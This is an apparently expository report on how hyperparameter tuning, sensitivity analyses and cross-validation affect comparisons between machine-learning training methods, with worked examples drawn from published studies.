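Giving every method the same number of trials is the easiest rule to state and check. It disadvantages a method with more hyperparameters, which needs more trials to cover its search space. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?* that it can also overstate the compute that tuning needs. If a learning rate makes training diverge, a user will notice within a few steps and stop. A method with many obviously bad settings may therefore take less compute to tune than one whose settings all look acceptable until training ends.

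Xiong and colleagues instead compared optimizers using Hyperband, a search procedure that stops weak trials early. Its basic step starts many configurations on short runs and repeatedly extends only the better ones. For example, eight configurations might train for 25 epochs, the best four continue to 50, the best two to 100 and the best one to 200. This takes 500 epochs, compared with 1,600 for eight full runs. In a small study, people choosing among ten learning rates behaved more like Hyperband than like random search. But early stopping is biased against configurations that start slowly. A high learning rate, for example, may look worse than a low one until the schedule lowers it.

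Giving each optimizer equal compute accounts for training steps that need more computation, but the result can depend on whether compute is measured in arithmetic or time. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimizers on models that generate text, molecules or images by reversing a gradual corruption of the data. On images, a SOAP step needed 0.3% more arithmetic than an AdamW step but took 190% more time. In the experiments by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, and AdamW led on both language models when the two optimizers had equal training time. A faster implementation of Muon could reverse that result, so the comparison reflects the code as much as the optimizers.

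A search range shared by all methods can suit one method better than another, just as a shared learning rate can. Bolatov and colleagues gave all seven optimizers largely the same grid for the common hyperparameters and widened it when a winning value lay on an edge. Ten of the selected values still lay on an edge, so wider ranges might have improved the results of those optimizers. They also fixed the warmup at 10% of training for every optimizer, a length they acknowledge is "optimal for none". Omi and colleagues describe a useful check for ranges that are too narrow. They compared the share of trials with a value close to a boundary among the best 10% of trials with the share among all trials. In the median case the difference was 0.1 percentage points, so the good configurations were not concentrated near the edges.

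Equal care is the most important standard for a claim about best scores, and the hardest to verify. It means that each method gets the search a competent person would run if they wanted that method to win. This includes tuning both methods for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on one image task twice, once for runs of 186,666 steps and once for 233,333. The median errors were almost the same, 22.7% and 22.6%, but the second run took 25% longer because its learning rate fell more slowly. Published results usually resemble the longer run, because the researchers wanted a low error and had no reason to finish quickly. A new method that matches such a result in less time may be no faster than the old one with a shorter schedule.

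The right standard depends on the claim. If the claim is about the best scores two methods can reach, the number of trials matters less than whether each search had stopped finding better scores, and the baseline can safely have more trials. If the claim is about users with limited compute, both methods should use the same total compute, including the search, and each method's search range and stopping rule should be fixed in advance. Equal numbers of trials are a decent substitute for equal compute when runs use about the same compute and the search spaces are of similar size.

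### AlgoPerf, a competition that includes the tuning

Dahl and colleagues built this second approach into a benchmark, AlgoPerf. An entry consists of a training algorithm and everything needed to tune it. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches fixed validation targets on eight tasks using the same hardware. In the external tuning track, entrants supply a single search space for all the tasks. The organisers draw five configurations from it (the original design had 20) and use the fastest result. They do this five times and take the median. The self-tuning track allows no separate trials, so any tuning has to happen within the timed run, which may last three times as long as a run in the external tuning track.

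*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. A version of Shampoo won the external track, training 28% faster on average than the baseline, NadamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of lowering the learning rate, won the self-tuning track and was 8% faster than that track's baseline. It was also about 10% faster than the external track's baseline on the seven tasks that both could train, although that baseline's result was the best of five parallel trials.

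No entry reached the target on every task. Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks and won mainly because it was reliable. The average speedups understate the value of reliability because they count a failed run as if it had succeeded just after the time limit. One entry with valid scores on only half the tasks still came third by average speedup.

With only five trials, entrants do better if their search spaces contain few bad settings. They could refine those spaces on the public tasks beforehand, so they may have done a good deal of searching that the five trials don't include. To discourage this, the organisers also tested entries on altered versions of the tasks. Leaving out the altered versions would have changed the ranking very little, but the prospect of being tested on them may have deterred entrants from tuning their search spaces to the public tasks.

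A win under these rules may not carry over to other conditions. Bolatov and colleagues gave every optimizer 50 or 100 trials, and Schedule-Free AdamW came last on all four of their tasks. On two of them, it had led for much of training, until the other optimizers' learning rates decayed. Both the tasks and the budgets differed from AlgoPerf's, so it isn't clear which explains the different result.

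### Lists and defaults from earlier searches

Someone who can run only a handful of trials can use the results of other people's searches. Medapati and colleagues ran 200 configurations of NadamW on the eight AlgoPerf tasks. They built short lists from these by repeatedly adding the configuration that most improved the results across tasks. To test the approach, they built each list from seven tasks and tried it on the eighth. Lists of five configurations reached the target on seven of the eight left-out tasks, while sweeps over five learning rates reached it on only two. On most tasks, a list did as well as at least 15 random trials.

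The lists gave no clear advantage on translation or on predicting ad clicks. Medapati and colleagues suggest that including more language tasks in the collection would have helped with translation. An older list, which other researchers had derived from much smaller problems, reached none of the eight targets. A list is therefore useful only for tasks that resemble those used to build it. Each list is also specific to one optimizer, so using one for NadamW and a quick sweep for a new optimizer would give NadamW the benefit of 1,600 earlier runs.

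Omi and colleagues tried a simpler version with a single configuration per algorithm. They set each hyperparameter to its median among the best 10% of trials on other environments. On 25 environments not used to choose these values, the average score was 0.70 (1 is the level of the recorded behaviour), compared with 0.47 for the library's defaults. Tuning on each environment gave 0.93. The single configurations therefore achieved about half the gain from tuning, and the remaining shortfall may differ between algorithms.

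### Short trials and staged tuning

Another way to save compute is to tune on short runs. Bolatov and colleagues ran their trials at 20% of the full training length, so 100 trials used at most as much compute as 20 full runs. They then retrained each winner at full length with three seeds. This gives a sound score for the chosen configuration, but it cannot recover a better configuration that the short trials rejected.

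Short trials can pick the wrong value for a setting when the best value depends on the length of training. The optimizer AdEMAMix keeps a slow-moving average of past gradients, and its setting β₃ determines how far back the average reaches. At 0.999 it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and at 0.9999 the last 10,000. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that SOAP with a setting tuned on runs of 16,000 steps beat AdEMAMix in longer runs when β₃ was 0.999. Raising β₃ to 0.9999 gave AdEMAMix its best results, whereas retuning SOAP changed almost nothing, so short trials had hurt AdEMAMix much more than SOAP. Running the best three or four configurations at full length, instead of only the winner, offers some protection, and so does retuning any setting that controls how far back an optimizer's averages reach.

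Staged tuning sets one or two hyperparameters first and the rest afterwards. Like coordinate descent, it can get stuck when they interact. Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by

$$10(x+y)^2 + (x-2)^2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the factors of ten by which the learning rate and weight decay exceed their starting values. The excess starts at 4. Multiplying the learning rate by ten raises it to 11, and changing the weight decay tenfold in either direction raises it to 14, so a search that changes one setting at a time stays where it is. Raising the rate tenfold and cutting the decay tenfold together would reduce the excess to 1. Hyperparameters that are likely to interact therefore belong in the same stage.

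### From small models to large ones

For the largest models, even a few full runs may be too expensive, so developers tune a smaller model and carry the settings over. A set of rules called muP (maximal update parametrization) adjusts these settings as the network gets wider. Its main rule for Adam is to reduce the learning rate in proportion to the increase in width. A unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, mostly in directions that push the sum the same way, so the output changes by about $n\eta$ times the size of a typical input. Doubling the width doubles this change, and halving the learning rate restores it. A rate of 0.004 that works at a width of 256 therefore becomes 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. The full rules also adjust the starting weights and treat the input and output layers separately.

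The calculation accounts for changes in width but not for longer training or a different batch size, either of which can change the best learning rate. Wang and Aitchison also found that the learning rate no longer carried over when they left the weight decay unchanged.

Hyperparameter scaling laws take a more empirical route. The experimenter tunes models of several sizes and fits a curve to the best values. Wen and colleagues used the form

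$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-u} D^{-v} + \beta$$

where $h$ is the best value of a hyperparameter, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data. Searches on small models supply the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $u$ and $v$, and errors in them grow with the distance of the prediction. If $\beta$ is negligible and $u$ is wrong by 0.2, the prediction for a model 20 times larger than any in the fit will be off by a further factor of about 1.8.

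An error of that size could easily affect a comparison. In the LoRA sweep by Lee and colleagues, a learning rate about 1.8 times too low reduced LoRA's score by 0.7 points, three times the gap between LoRA and PiSSA when both were tuned. The safest check is to run a small sweep for both methods at the largest feasible size, using the predicted value and one value on either side. An experimenter who checks the prediction only for the baseline, as Wen and colleagues did at their largest size, can't tell how far the new method falls short of its own tuned performance.

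## What a sensitivity analysis can and cannot show

A sensitivity analysis changes a hyperparameter to see how much a result changes. A simple one tries one value on either side of a predicted learning rate. The result can be one method's score or the gap between two methods. If doubling the batch size lowers both methods' scores by three points, the scores are sensitive to batch size but the gap is not. If it lowers only one score, the gap changes too. Analyzing the new method's score alone therefore gives little evidence about whether it beats the baseline.

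### One setting at a time, or all together

In a one-at-a-time sweep, the experimenter starts from a chosen configuration and tries several values of one hyperparameter, then resets it before moving on to the next. With five hyperparameters and five values each, this takes 21 configurations, while a full grid search takes 3,125. The sweep produces one curve per hyperparameter, which is easy to read because only that hyperparameter changes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts a method as insensitive if its curve stays reasonably flat over a wide range of values.

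Like staged tuning, though, the sweep misses improvements that need two settings to change together. Let $u$ and $v$ be the base-2 logarithms of the factors by which two settings differ from their defaults, so that $u = 1$ means doubling the first. Suppose the loss is

$$(u+v)^2 + 0.1\,(u-v-4)^2$$

| First setting | Second × ¼ | Second × ½ | Second × 1 | Second × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × ½ | 9.9 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
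| × 1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | **1.6** | 3.5 |
| × 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| × 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

A sweep that changes one setting at a time from the default covers only the row and column that pass through the default's loss of 1.6. Doubling or halving either setting alone increases the loss, and larger steps increase it further, so the default looks like the best choice. The sweep never tests quadrupling the first setting while quartering the second, which would bring the loss to zero. If a rival method's best loss is 1.0, the rival has the lower loss at every point of the sweep, and its lead looks robust even though the first method can do better.

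Trying more closely spaced values while varying one hyperparameter at a time barely helps, since the lowest loss it can reach is about 1.45. A joint grid that tries both hyperparameters at half, the same and double their original values takes nine runs and finds a loss of 0.4 at a corner, a sign that the experimenter should extend the range.

A one-at-a-time sweep covers even less of the search space as the number of hyperparameters grows. If the space is a cube with the default at its centre, changing one setting at a time can reach the faces but never the corners, so every tested point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. In ten dimensions, that ball fills 0.25% of the cube's volume. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) therefore calls such an analysis perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear.

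### Dividing up the variance

Functional ANOVA uses trials from across the whole search space to estimate how much of the variation in scores each hyperparameter explains. It can reuse the trials from an earlier search. As *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) and *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describe it, the procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a model, often a random forest, that predicts the score from the configuration.
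2. For each value of one hyperparameter, average the predicted score over all values of the others.
3. Divide the variance of those averages by the total variance. The result is that hyperparameter's share, and the variance that no single hyperparameter explains belongs to combinations.

For the invented loss, on a five-by-five grid from a quarter to four times the default, each setting explains 21% of the variance and the interaction between them explains 58%. When the interaction's share is that large, curves that vary one setting at a time may be misleading. The shares depend on the range of the grid, and on the three-by-three grid the interaction explains 51%. As *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out, the shares also don't show whether to raise or lower a setting.

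Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, did not need a fitted model because they had run every configuration. They trained a small network with 62,208 configurations, four times on each of four datasets, for nearly a million runs in total. On the protein dataset, the learning rate had the largest share over the whole grid. But all the shares for single settings and pairs were small, because the worst errors came from rare combinations of several values. Computing the shares of larger combinations was infeasible even with the complete grid.

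The picture changed near the best configuration. There, doubling the learning rate raised the error by only 0.7%, while switching the first layer's activation function from ReLU to tanh raised it by 40%. So the learning rate mattered most for avoiding bad configurations and hardly at all for small adjustments to a good one. (The best rate was also the lowest in the grid on all four datasets, so even this exhaustive search may have missed better values.)

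Someone comparing well-tuned methods cares mostly about the hyperparameter settings that perform well. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) measured each hyperparameter's importance among those settings by comparing its values in the best 10% of trials with its values in all trials. The further apart the two distributions are, the more precisely a user has to set that hyperparameter. For four optimizers on nine tasks, the learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters.

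Tuning the learning rate alone is not always enough. Omi and colleagues found that it had the most influence for every algorithm on Atari games, but that in continuous control, tuning only the learning rate and a few other standard optimizer settings could miss the main source of variation for several algorithms. They measured influence by rank correlation, which can be near zero even for an important hyperparameter if its best value lies in the middle of the range. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that the learning rate was the largest single factor in image and text classification, but accounted for only 24% to 32% of total importance.

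### Reporting a conclusion over all reasonable settings

Multiverse analysis comes from psychology, where researchers can process the same data in many defensible ways. In a multiverse analysis, they list the reasonable options for each decision, repeat the analysis for every combination, and report all the results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed doing the same with hyperparameters. This takes as much compute as running a joint grid for every method in the comparison.

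A specification curve can display the results of a sensitivity analysis by sorting them from lowest to highest and marking below each one the options that produced it. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied this to a published study and found that few combinations of options gave an outcome similar to the published one. The marks under the curve showed that the original hypotheses all held only when one time window was 45 days long.

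Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, reduced the computation needed by fitting a statistical model to a limited number of runs and choosing new runs where they would most reduce the model's uncertainty. They revisited the dispute over Adam and momentum on CIFAR-10, using 96 combinations of learning rate and Adam's ε. Momentum performed better over a broad middle range of learning rates, and Adam performed better below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at the top of the range. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance gap between them, and ε explained almost none.

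Bell and colleagues found insensitivity to ε, while Choi and colleagues closed the gap by searching over it. Both results can be right because they concern different values of ε. Bell and colleagues considered only values up to 10⁻⁴, the range they thought reasonable, and the search by Choi and colleagues had settled on values between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰. The disagreement is about which values a reasonable range should include.

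Their second analysis gives a real example of settings compensating for each other. Across several image classifiers, test accuracy had almost no correlation with learning rate (0.08) and a weak one with batch size (−0.2). But the plotted results for two of the three datasets show a band of high accuracy where learning rate and batch size increased together, with accuracy falling when either was too large for the other. The formal test gave odds of less than two to one in favour of an interaction, so the band is the better evidence for it.

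Researchers disagree about how to read a multiverse. Some count the share of results that support a claim. According to *IPMAN* (2026), scholars tend to reject this and say the purpose is to find which choices change the answer. The second view is clearly right for hyperparameters, because the share depends on which values are tested. In the invented table near the start, A beats B at two of three learning rates, although B's best score is better. Adding a few more low rates could raise A's share to 80% or 90% without changing either method. Bell and colleagues also gave both optimizers the same learning rate in each combination, so their map shows the gaps between optimizers that were not tuned separately. The size of a region on the map reflects the chosen range as much as the optimizers.

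Adding options that nobody would defend can also make a sound result look fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses from social science, keeping only specifications that fitted a stated account of cause and effect. One verdict of fragility survived, one depended on specifications without that justification, and one reversed. Similarly, a learning rate at which every run diverges belongs in a report on how wide the usable range is, but should not count when judging which method is better.

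### What a sweep rules out

If a ranking survives a sweep, it holds at the tested values of the tested hyperparameters, with everything else left where it was. Several other explanations for the result remain open:

- Values outside the range, or hyperparameters that the experimenter did not vary, might reverse it.
- Changing two settings together might reverse it, as in the invented loss above, unless the sweep was a joint grid.
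- The ranking may not carry over to another dataset. In the experiments by Klein and Hutter, tanh in the first layer was a bad choice for the protein data but part of the best configuration on two of the other three datasets.
- The baseline may be badly tuned, if the experimenter swept only the new method.

*TRACED* (2025), which proposes a method for generating training environments for agents, includes a sweep of the last kind. The sweep varies the method's two new weights, with one seed per setting, and the paper concludes that the method works well without extensive tuning. On one maze, lowering the first weight from 1 to 0.75 reduced the score from 0.79 to 0.26, while other changes raised it to 1.00. With one seed, we can't tell whether the weight or chance caused the drop. Even if the scores had not changed at all, the sweep would not show that the baselines had suitable settings.

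*Frontier Learning* instead swept the learning rate for two baselines, which is the right side to sweep when the claim is that the new method is better. In the task, DICE, a language model must give the exact probabilities of dice rolls. The new method reached 71.8%, and the two baselines reached 33.3% and 31.9%. Neither baseline got above about 35% at any of the six learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

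The single seed hardly matters here, because the baselines' averages over four seeds at the original rate had reported uncertainties of 1.2 and 1.5 points, far too small to account for a gap of more than 36 points. The sweep is good evidence that a poor learning rate does not explain the DICE result. It doesn't test changes to the batch size, the number of attempts per problem, or several settings at once.

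The sweep on DICE is also weaker evidence about the paper's other tasks. The new method led the best baseline by 4.1 points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and by 3.7 points on decimal arithmetic. The experimenters did not repeat the sweep on either task, and poorly chosen hyperparameters could have lowered the baseline's score enough to account for either lead, even if a drop of that size would be far too small to matter on DICE.

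### A robustness claim that more seeds did not support

Showing that a method is insensitive takes more runs than the DICE check did, because the differences between settings may be small. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trains agents by telling them which of two attempts went better, without numerical rewards. A sweep with three seeds had suggested that this method was the least sensitive one tested. Yu then preregistered a larger test, writing down the analysis and decision rule before the runs. It covered every combination of three learning rates and three numbers of update epochs, with ten seeds per setting.

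The measure was how much of a method's best performance remains at its worst setting:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{worst} - R_0}{\text{best} - R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is a floor at about the level of a random policy. The other two methods, GRPO and PPO, are standard algorithms that use numerical rewards.

| Task | Comparisons only | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
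| Acrobot | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The order of PPO and the new method reversed between the two tasks. The 95% intervals for the difference between them excluded zero on both tasks, so the reversal was probably not chance. Yu had predicted that the new method would be more robust than PPO on both, and dropped the claim.

Retention is especially unreliable with few seeds because it uses the highest and lowest of nine averages. Noise widens the gap between them, so a method whose runs vary more will look more sensitive to its hyperparameters, even if the hyperparameters have no effect.

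The grid also affected the LunarLander result. PPO scored 114 at the shared default and 149 at its best setting, which was the corner with the highest learning rate and the most epochs. The new method scored 155 at both the default and its own best setting. Its lead shrinks from 41 points to 6 when each method uses its best setting, and PPO might have improved further beyond the corner. PPO's retention is low partly because the grid extends far into settings that are too low for it and stops before its scores have clearly peaked. A grid centred on PPO's best region could have made it look much more robust.

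### Measuring how much tuning a method needs

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity by what a user loses by keeping one configuration for every environment (a simulated task such as making a robot walk). They first rescale scores so that environments are comparable. For each environment $e$ and configuration $h$, let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the rescaled score. Then

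$$\Phi = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{tuned for each environment}} - \underbrace{\max_h \operatorname{mean}_e \Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{best single configuration}}$$

Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning separately for each environment gives an average score of 0.85. The best single configuration is the second, which averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which in this report's terms is the average shortfall from using the best single configuration in both environments.

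Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise some part of its input or learning signal. Developers often recommend such normalisation to make tuning easier. The study tested 625 configurations of each algorithm, with 200 runs per configuration in each of five simulated robot environments. This took 4.3 million runs and the equivalent of about 4.5 years on one graphics card. No variant clearly both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. The three that normalise the "advantage", an estimate of how much better an action was than expected, raised both the score and sensitivity.

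The plot shows the tuned score against sensitivity, with the original PPO at the centre and a diagonal line through it. Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the best single-configuration score, so a variant on the diagonal has the same single-configuration score as the original. One of the three variants gained more in tuned score than in sensitivity, which makes it better even for someone who uses one configuration everywhere. The other two gained more in sensitivity, so they are better for people who tune in each environment but worse for people who use one configuration.

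Two methods can have the same sensitivity even when one needs a single hyperparameter tuned and the other needs many. A second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, captures this difference. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

Both measures depend on the experiment's design. Adding easy environments where every configuration does well makes a method look less sensitive, although the rescaling partly counters this. Adkins and colleagues also left out configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs, which removes some of the failures a user would encounter. With few seeds, $\Phi$ tends to be too high, because the first term uses the best score in each environment, and that score is partly luck. The 200 runs largely prevent this, but few other researchers could run that many.

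### Whether low sensitivity counts as performance

A method that scores equally badly at every hyperparameter setting has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity should be read alongside the score. It is harder to decide whether a method that needs little tuning should rank above one with a higher peak score. The organisers of AlgoPerf's self-tuning track in effect favour the method that needs little tuning, since each entry in the latest round had to use the same configuration, apart from the batch size, on nine tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues argue that sweeps are often too expensive for large training jobs, so users need optimizers that work without them.

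They also ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. The scores below are average speeds relative to the time limit, so higher is better.

| Optimizer | Tuned for each task | Best single configuration | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when tuned for each task, but NAdamW is slightly ahead without that tuning. The search covered five hyperparameters for Muon and three for NAdamW, so 100 trials covered Muon's space more thinly. Only 1% of DiLoCo's configurations did very badly, compared with about 70% for Muon and NAdamW, yet the DiLoCo entry came last of 13 in the competition.

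One objection to ranking by a single configuration is that the result then depends on the skill of whoever chose the configuration. Changing only the hyperparameters raised the Muon code's score from 0.31 to 0.42. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but its warmup was so long that its distinctive slow average never took effect, which made it a well-tuned AdamW. A version with the average working came twelfth.

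The first column is more useful to someone who can tune the method for each task, and the second to someone who can't. Subtracting a penalty for sensitivity from the peak score would help neither of them, because the single-configuration score already reflects the performance lost by not tuning. It seems better to report both columns, along with how much searching went into the single configuration.

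## What cross-validation and repeated runs can and cannot show

Unlike a sensitivity analysis, which varies the hyperparameters, cross-validation and repeated runs usually keep them fixed and vary the data or the seed. Either can provide error bars and a significance test. These are good evidence about the configurations tested, but they give no information about any others.

### How K-fold cross-validation works

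With 1,000 examples and K = 5, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into five parts, called folds, of 200 each.
2. Train a model on four of the folds (800 examples).
3. Score it on the remaining fold.
4. Do the same four more times, each time with a new model and a different fold held out.
5. Average the five scores.

In five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples, each of five models trains on 800 examples and is tested on the other 200, so every example is used for testing exactly once. This helps when data is scarce and a single held-out set would be too small to give a stable score. The five models' average score is usually slightly worse than the score of a model trained on all 1,000 examples, because each of the five trains on less data.

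More folds reduce that effect but require more training runs. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the most folds, with one example in each. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, compared it with ten-fold cross-validation on 100 simulated datasets of 80 examples each. With a stable classifier, the standard deviation of the estimates across datasets was 5.5 points for leave-one-out and 6.0 for ten folds. With an unstable decision tree, it was 8.8 for leave-one-out and 7.5 for ten folds. Leave-one-out took eight times as many training runs for little or no benefit, and with 80 examples either estimate could easily be wrong by several points.

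Researchers run cross-validation once to estimate the error of a fixed training procedure. To choose hyperparameters, they run it for every configuration and keep the one with the best average. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician M. Stone had already pointed out that these tasks need different procedures, yet researchers still tend to report the winner's cross-validation error, which is too optimistic, as its expected performance.

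For either purpose, every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. Baygin and colleagues show why with 60 randomly labelled examples and 10,000 meaningless features. Choosing the most promising features from the whole dataset before making the folds gave an accuracy of 93.3%. Choosing them again within each training set gave 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

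The folds also have to match the claim being tested. In another constructed example from the same guide, a classifier for medical examinations scored 93.0% when every fold mixed patients from three centres, but 76.7% when each fold consisted of one centre left out of the training data.

### What folds and seeds leave fixed

The shortfall identity from the start needs one more term when the scores are noisy:

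$$\text{measured gap} = (A^* - B^*) + (s_B - s_A) + \text{noise}$$

Averaging over folds and seeds reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce how far each method falls short of its tuned performance, because each method keeps the same unsearched configuration in every run. A highly significant difference between two methods can therefore still be due entirely to tuning, however many folds or seeds are used.

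In the LoRA measurements by Lee and colleagues, PiSSA led LoRA by more than four points at a low learning rate and trailed by as much at a high one. If scores varied between runs about as much at those rates as they did at the best learning rates, each gap is about seven standard errors. Two researchers using three seeds each, one at the low rate and the other at the high rate, could therefore publish statistically significant but contradictory results about methods that score nearly the same after tuning.

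Repeated runs are still necessary to check whether a lead came from one lucky seed. New seeds change only the random choices within a training run, while new folds also change which examples the model is trained and tested on. Running ten seeds on one test set therefore doesn't test whether the ranking would hold on another. Varying both seeds and folds may still miss the largest source of variation, the choice of configuration, which usually mattered more than the seed in the experiments by Omi and colleagues.

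### Why fold scores depend on each other

The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, is correct only if the measurements are independent. Scores from different folds are not independent. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, and each example is used to test one model and train the other nine. A few unusual examples can therefore affect all ten scores.

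Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what the dependence does. With $n$ examples in folds of $m$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

$\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error on a single example, $\omega$ is the covariance between the errors on two examples from the same fold, and $\gamma$ is that covariance for two examples from different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. For 100 examples in ten folds, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and both covariances equal to 0.02, the three terms are 0.01, 0.0018 and 0.018. The true variance is about three times what the usual formula gives, so the error bars should be 1.7 times as wide.

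Bengio and Grandvalet proved that estimating the covariances from the same run cannot give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data. They first show that an unbiased formula would have to be a weighted sum of products of pairs of errors, counting each squared error as a pair. The expected value of each product is a variance or covariance plus $\mu^2$, the square of the mean error. To match the variance above, the total weights on the three kinds of product must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which add up to 1. But the weights must add up to 0 to cancel $\mu^2$, so no formula can meet both conditions. Repeating the procedure with new folds does not solve this problem because, as they also show, the new folds do not provide independent measurements.

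How much the covariance terms matter depends on the data and the training procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a hard case with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of them relevant. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. The covariance terms matter much less when there is plenty of data and the procedure learns nearly the same model from every training set.

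Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many training sets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the particular model trained on the data at hand. This makes it more useful to a researcher comparing how two methods do on average than to someone about to deploy one trained model.

### A corrected test for two methods

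To compare two methods, a researcher can score both on the same splits and test whether the average difference is too large to be chance. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for the overlap between splits:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}}$$

where $J$ is the number of splits, $\bar d$ the average difference and $s$ its standard deviation across splits. The uncorrected test has only $1/J$ inside the bracket.

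Suppose A beats B by an average of one point over ten folds, and the difference has a standard deviation of one point across folds. The uncorrected $t$ is $1/\sqrt{0.1} = 3.16$. Each test fold is a ninth the size of its training set, so the corrected value is $1/\sqrt{0.1 + 0.111} = 2.18$. The threshold for significance at the 5% level with ten folds is 2.26, so the difference is clearly significant before the correction but falls just short of significance after it.

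Running more splits helps only up to a point. With 100 splits and the same average and standard deviation, the uncorrected $t$ rises to 10, but the corrected $t$ rises only to 2.87. The corrected $t$ can never exceed 3, however many splits are run, because the second term in the bracket does not shrink. The splits all reuse the same examples, so only more data would help.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on samples of 300 examples from a letter recognition dataset. They set the tests to reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it much more often, while the corrected one stayed close to 10%.

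They derived the correction for repeated random splits, whose test sets can overlap, and approximated the correlation between splits by assuming that the error on a test example does not depend on which training examples the model had. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that K-fold cross-validation is a different procedure, since its test folds never overlap. The formula is therefore only an approximation for folds, though a reasonable one, and the difference between 2.18 and 2.26 is too small to base a conclusion on.

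No correction of this kind adjusts for the shortfalls. With the same standard deviation over ten folds, A's four-point lead in the invented table near the start would have a corrected $t$ of 8.7, even though B's best score is better than A's.

### The best of many trials looks too good

When researchers use cross-validation, or a single validation set, to choose between configurations, the winner's score is biased upward. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 81.9%, but the winner's expected accuracy on new data is still 80%. The excess is about 1.2 points with five configurations and 2.5 with 100, so it grows slowly with the number of trials.

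The amount by which the best score exceeds true accuracy is proportional to the noise, which depends mainly on how many examples produce the score. Baygin and colleagues calculate that the best of 50 pipelines, each with a true accuracy of 86%, will score about 91.2% on a test set of 200. On 20,000 examples, the noise would be a tenth as large and the excess about half a point. These estimates are a little high, because real configurations scored on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. The excess is also smaller when some configurations really are better, since luck then has less influence on which one wins.

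With very little data, the bias can be very large. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets of 40 examples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned two hyperparameters of a support vector machine classifier by leave-one-out cross-validation. On 38% of the datasets, the chosen configuration's estimated error was below 30%. The bias came from reporting the same score they had used to choose the configuration, not from the leak described earlier, since they selected features afresh inside every loop.

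Selection bias can distort comparisons between methods as well as individual scores. If two methods are equally good and a paper reports the best of 20 validation scores for one and a single score for the other, the searched method will seem 1.9 points better at the noise level above. Scoring the reported configuration of each method on fresh test data removes this advantage.

Readers often cannot tell how many trials went into a score. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, note that people who try different ways of preparing their data, such as different ways of filling in missing values, are tuning by hand, often without realizing it. They then don't report these trials or account for them in the evaluation. The scores in a paper that describes its settings as "fixed" may therefore still have some selection bias.

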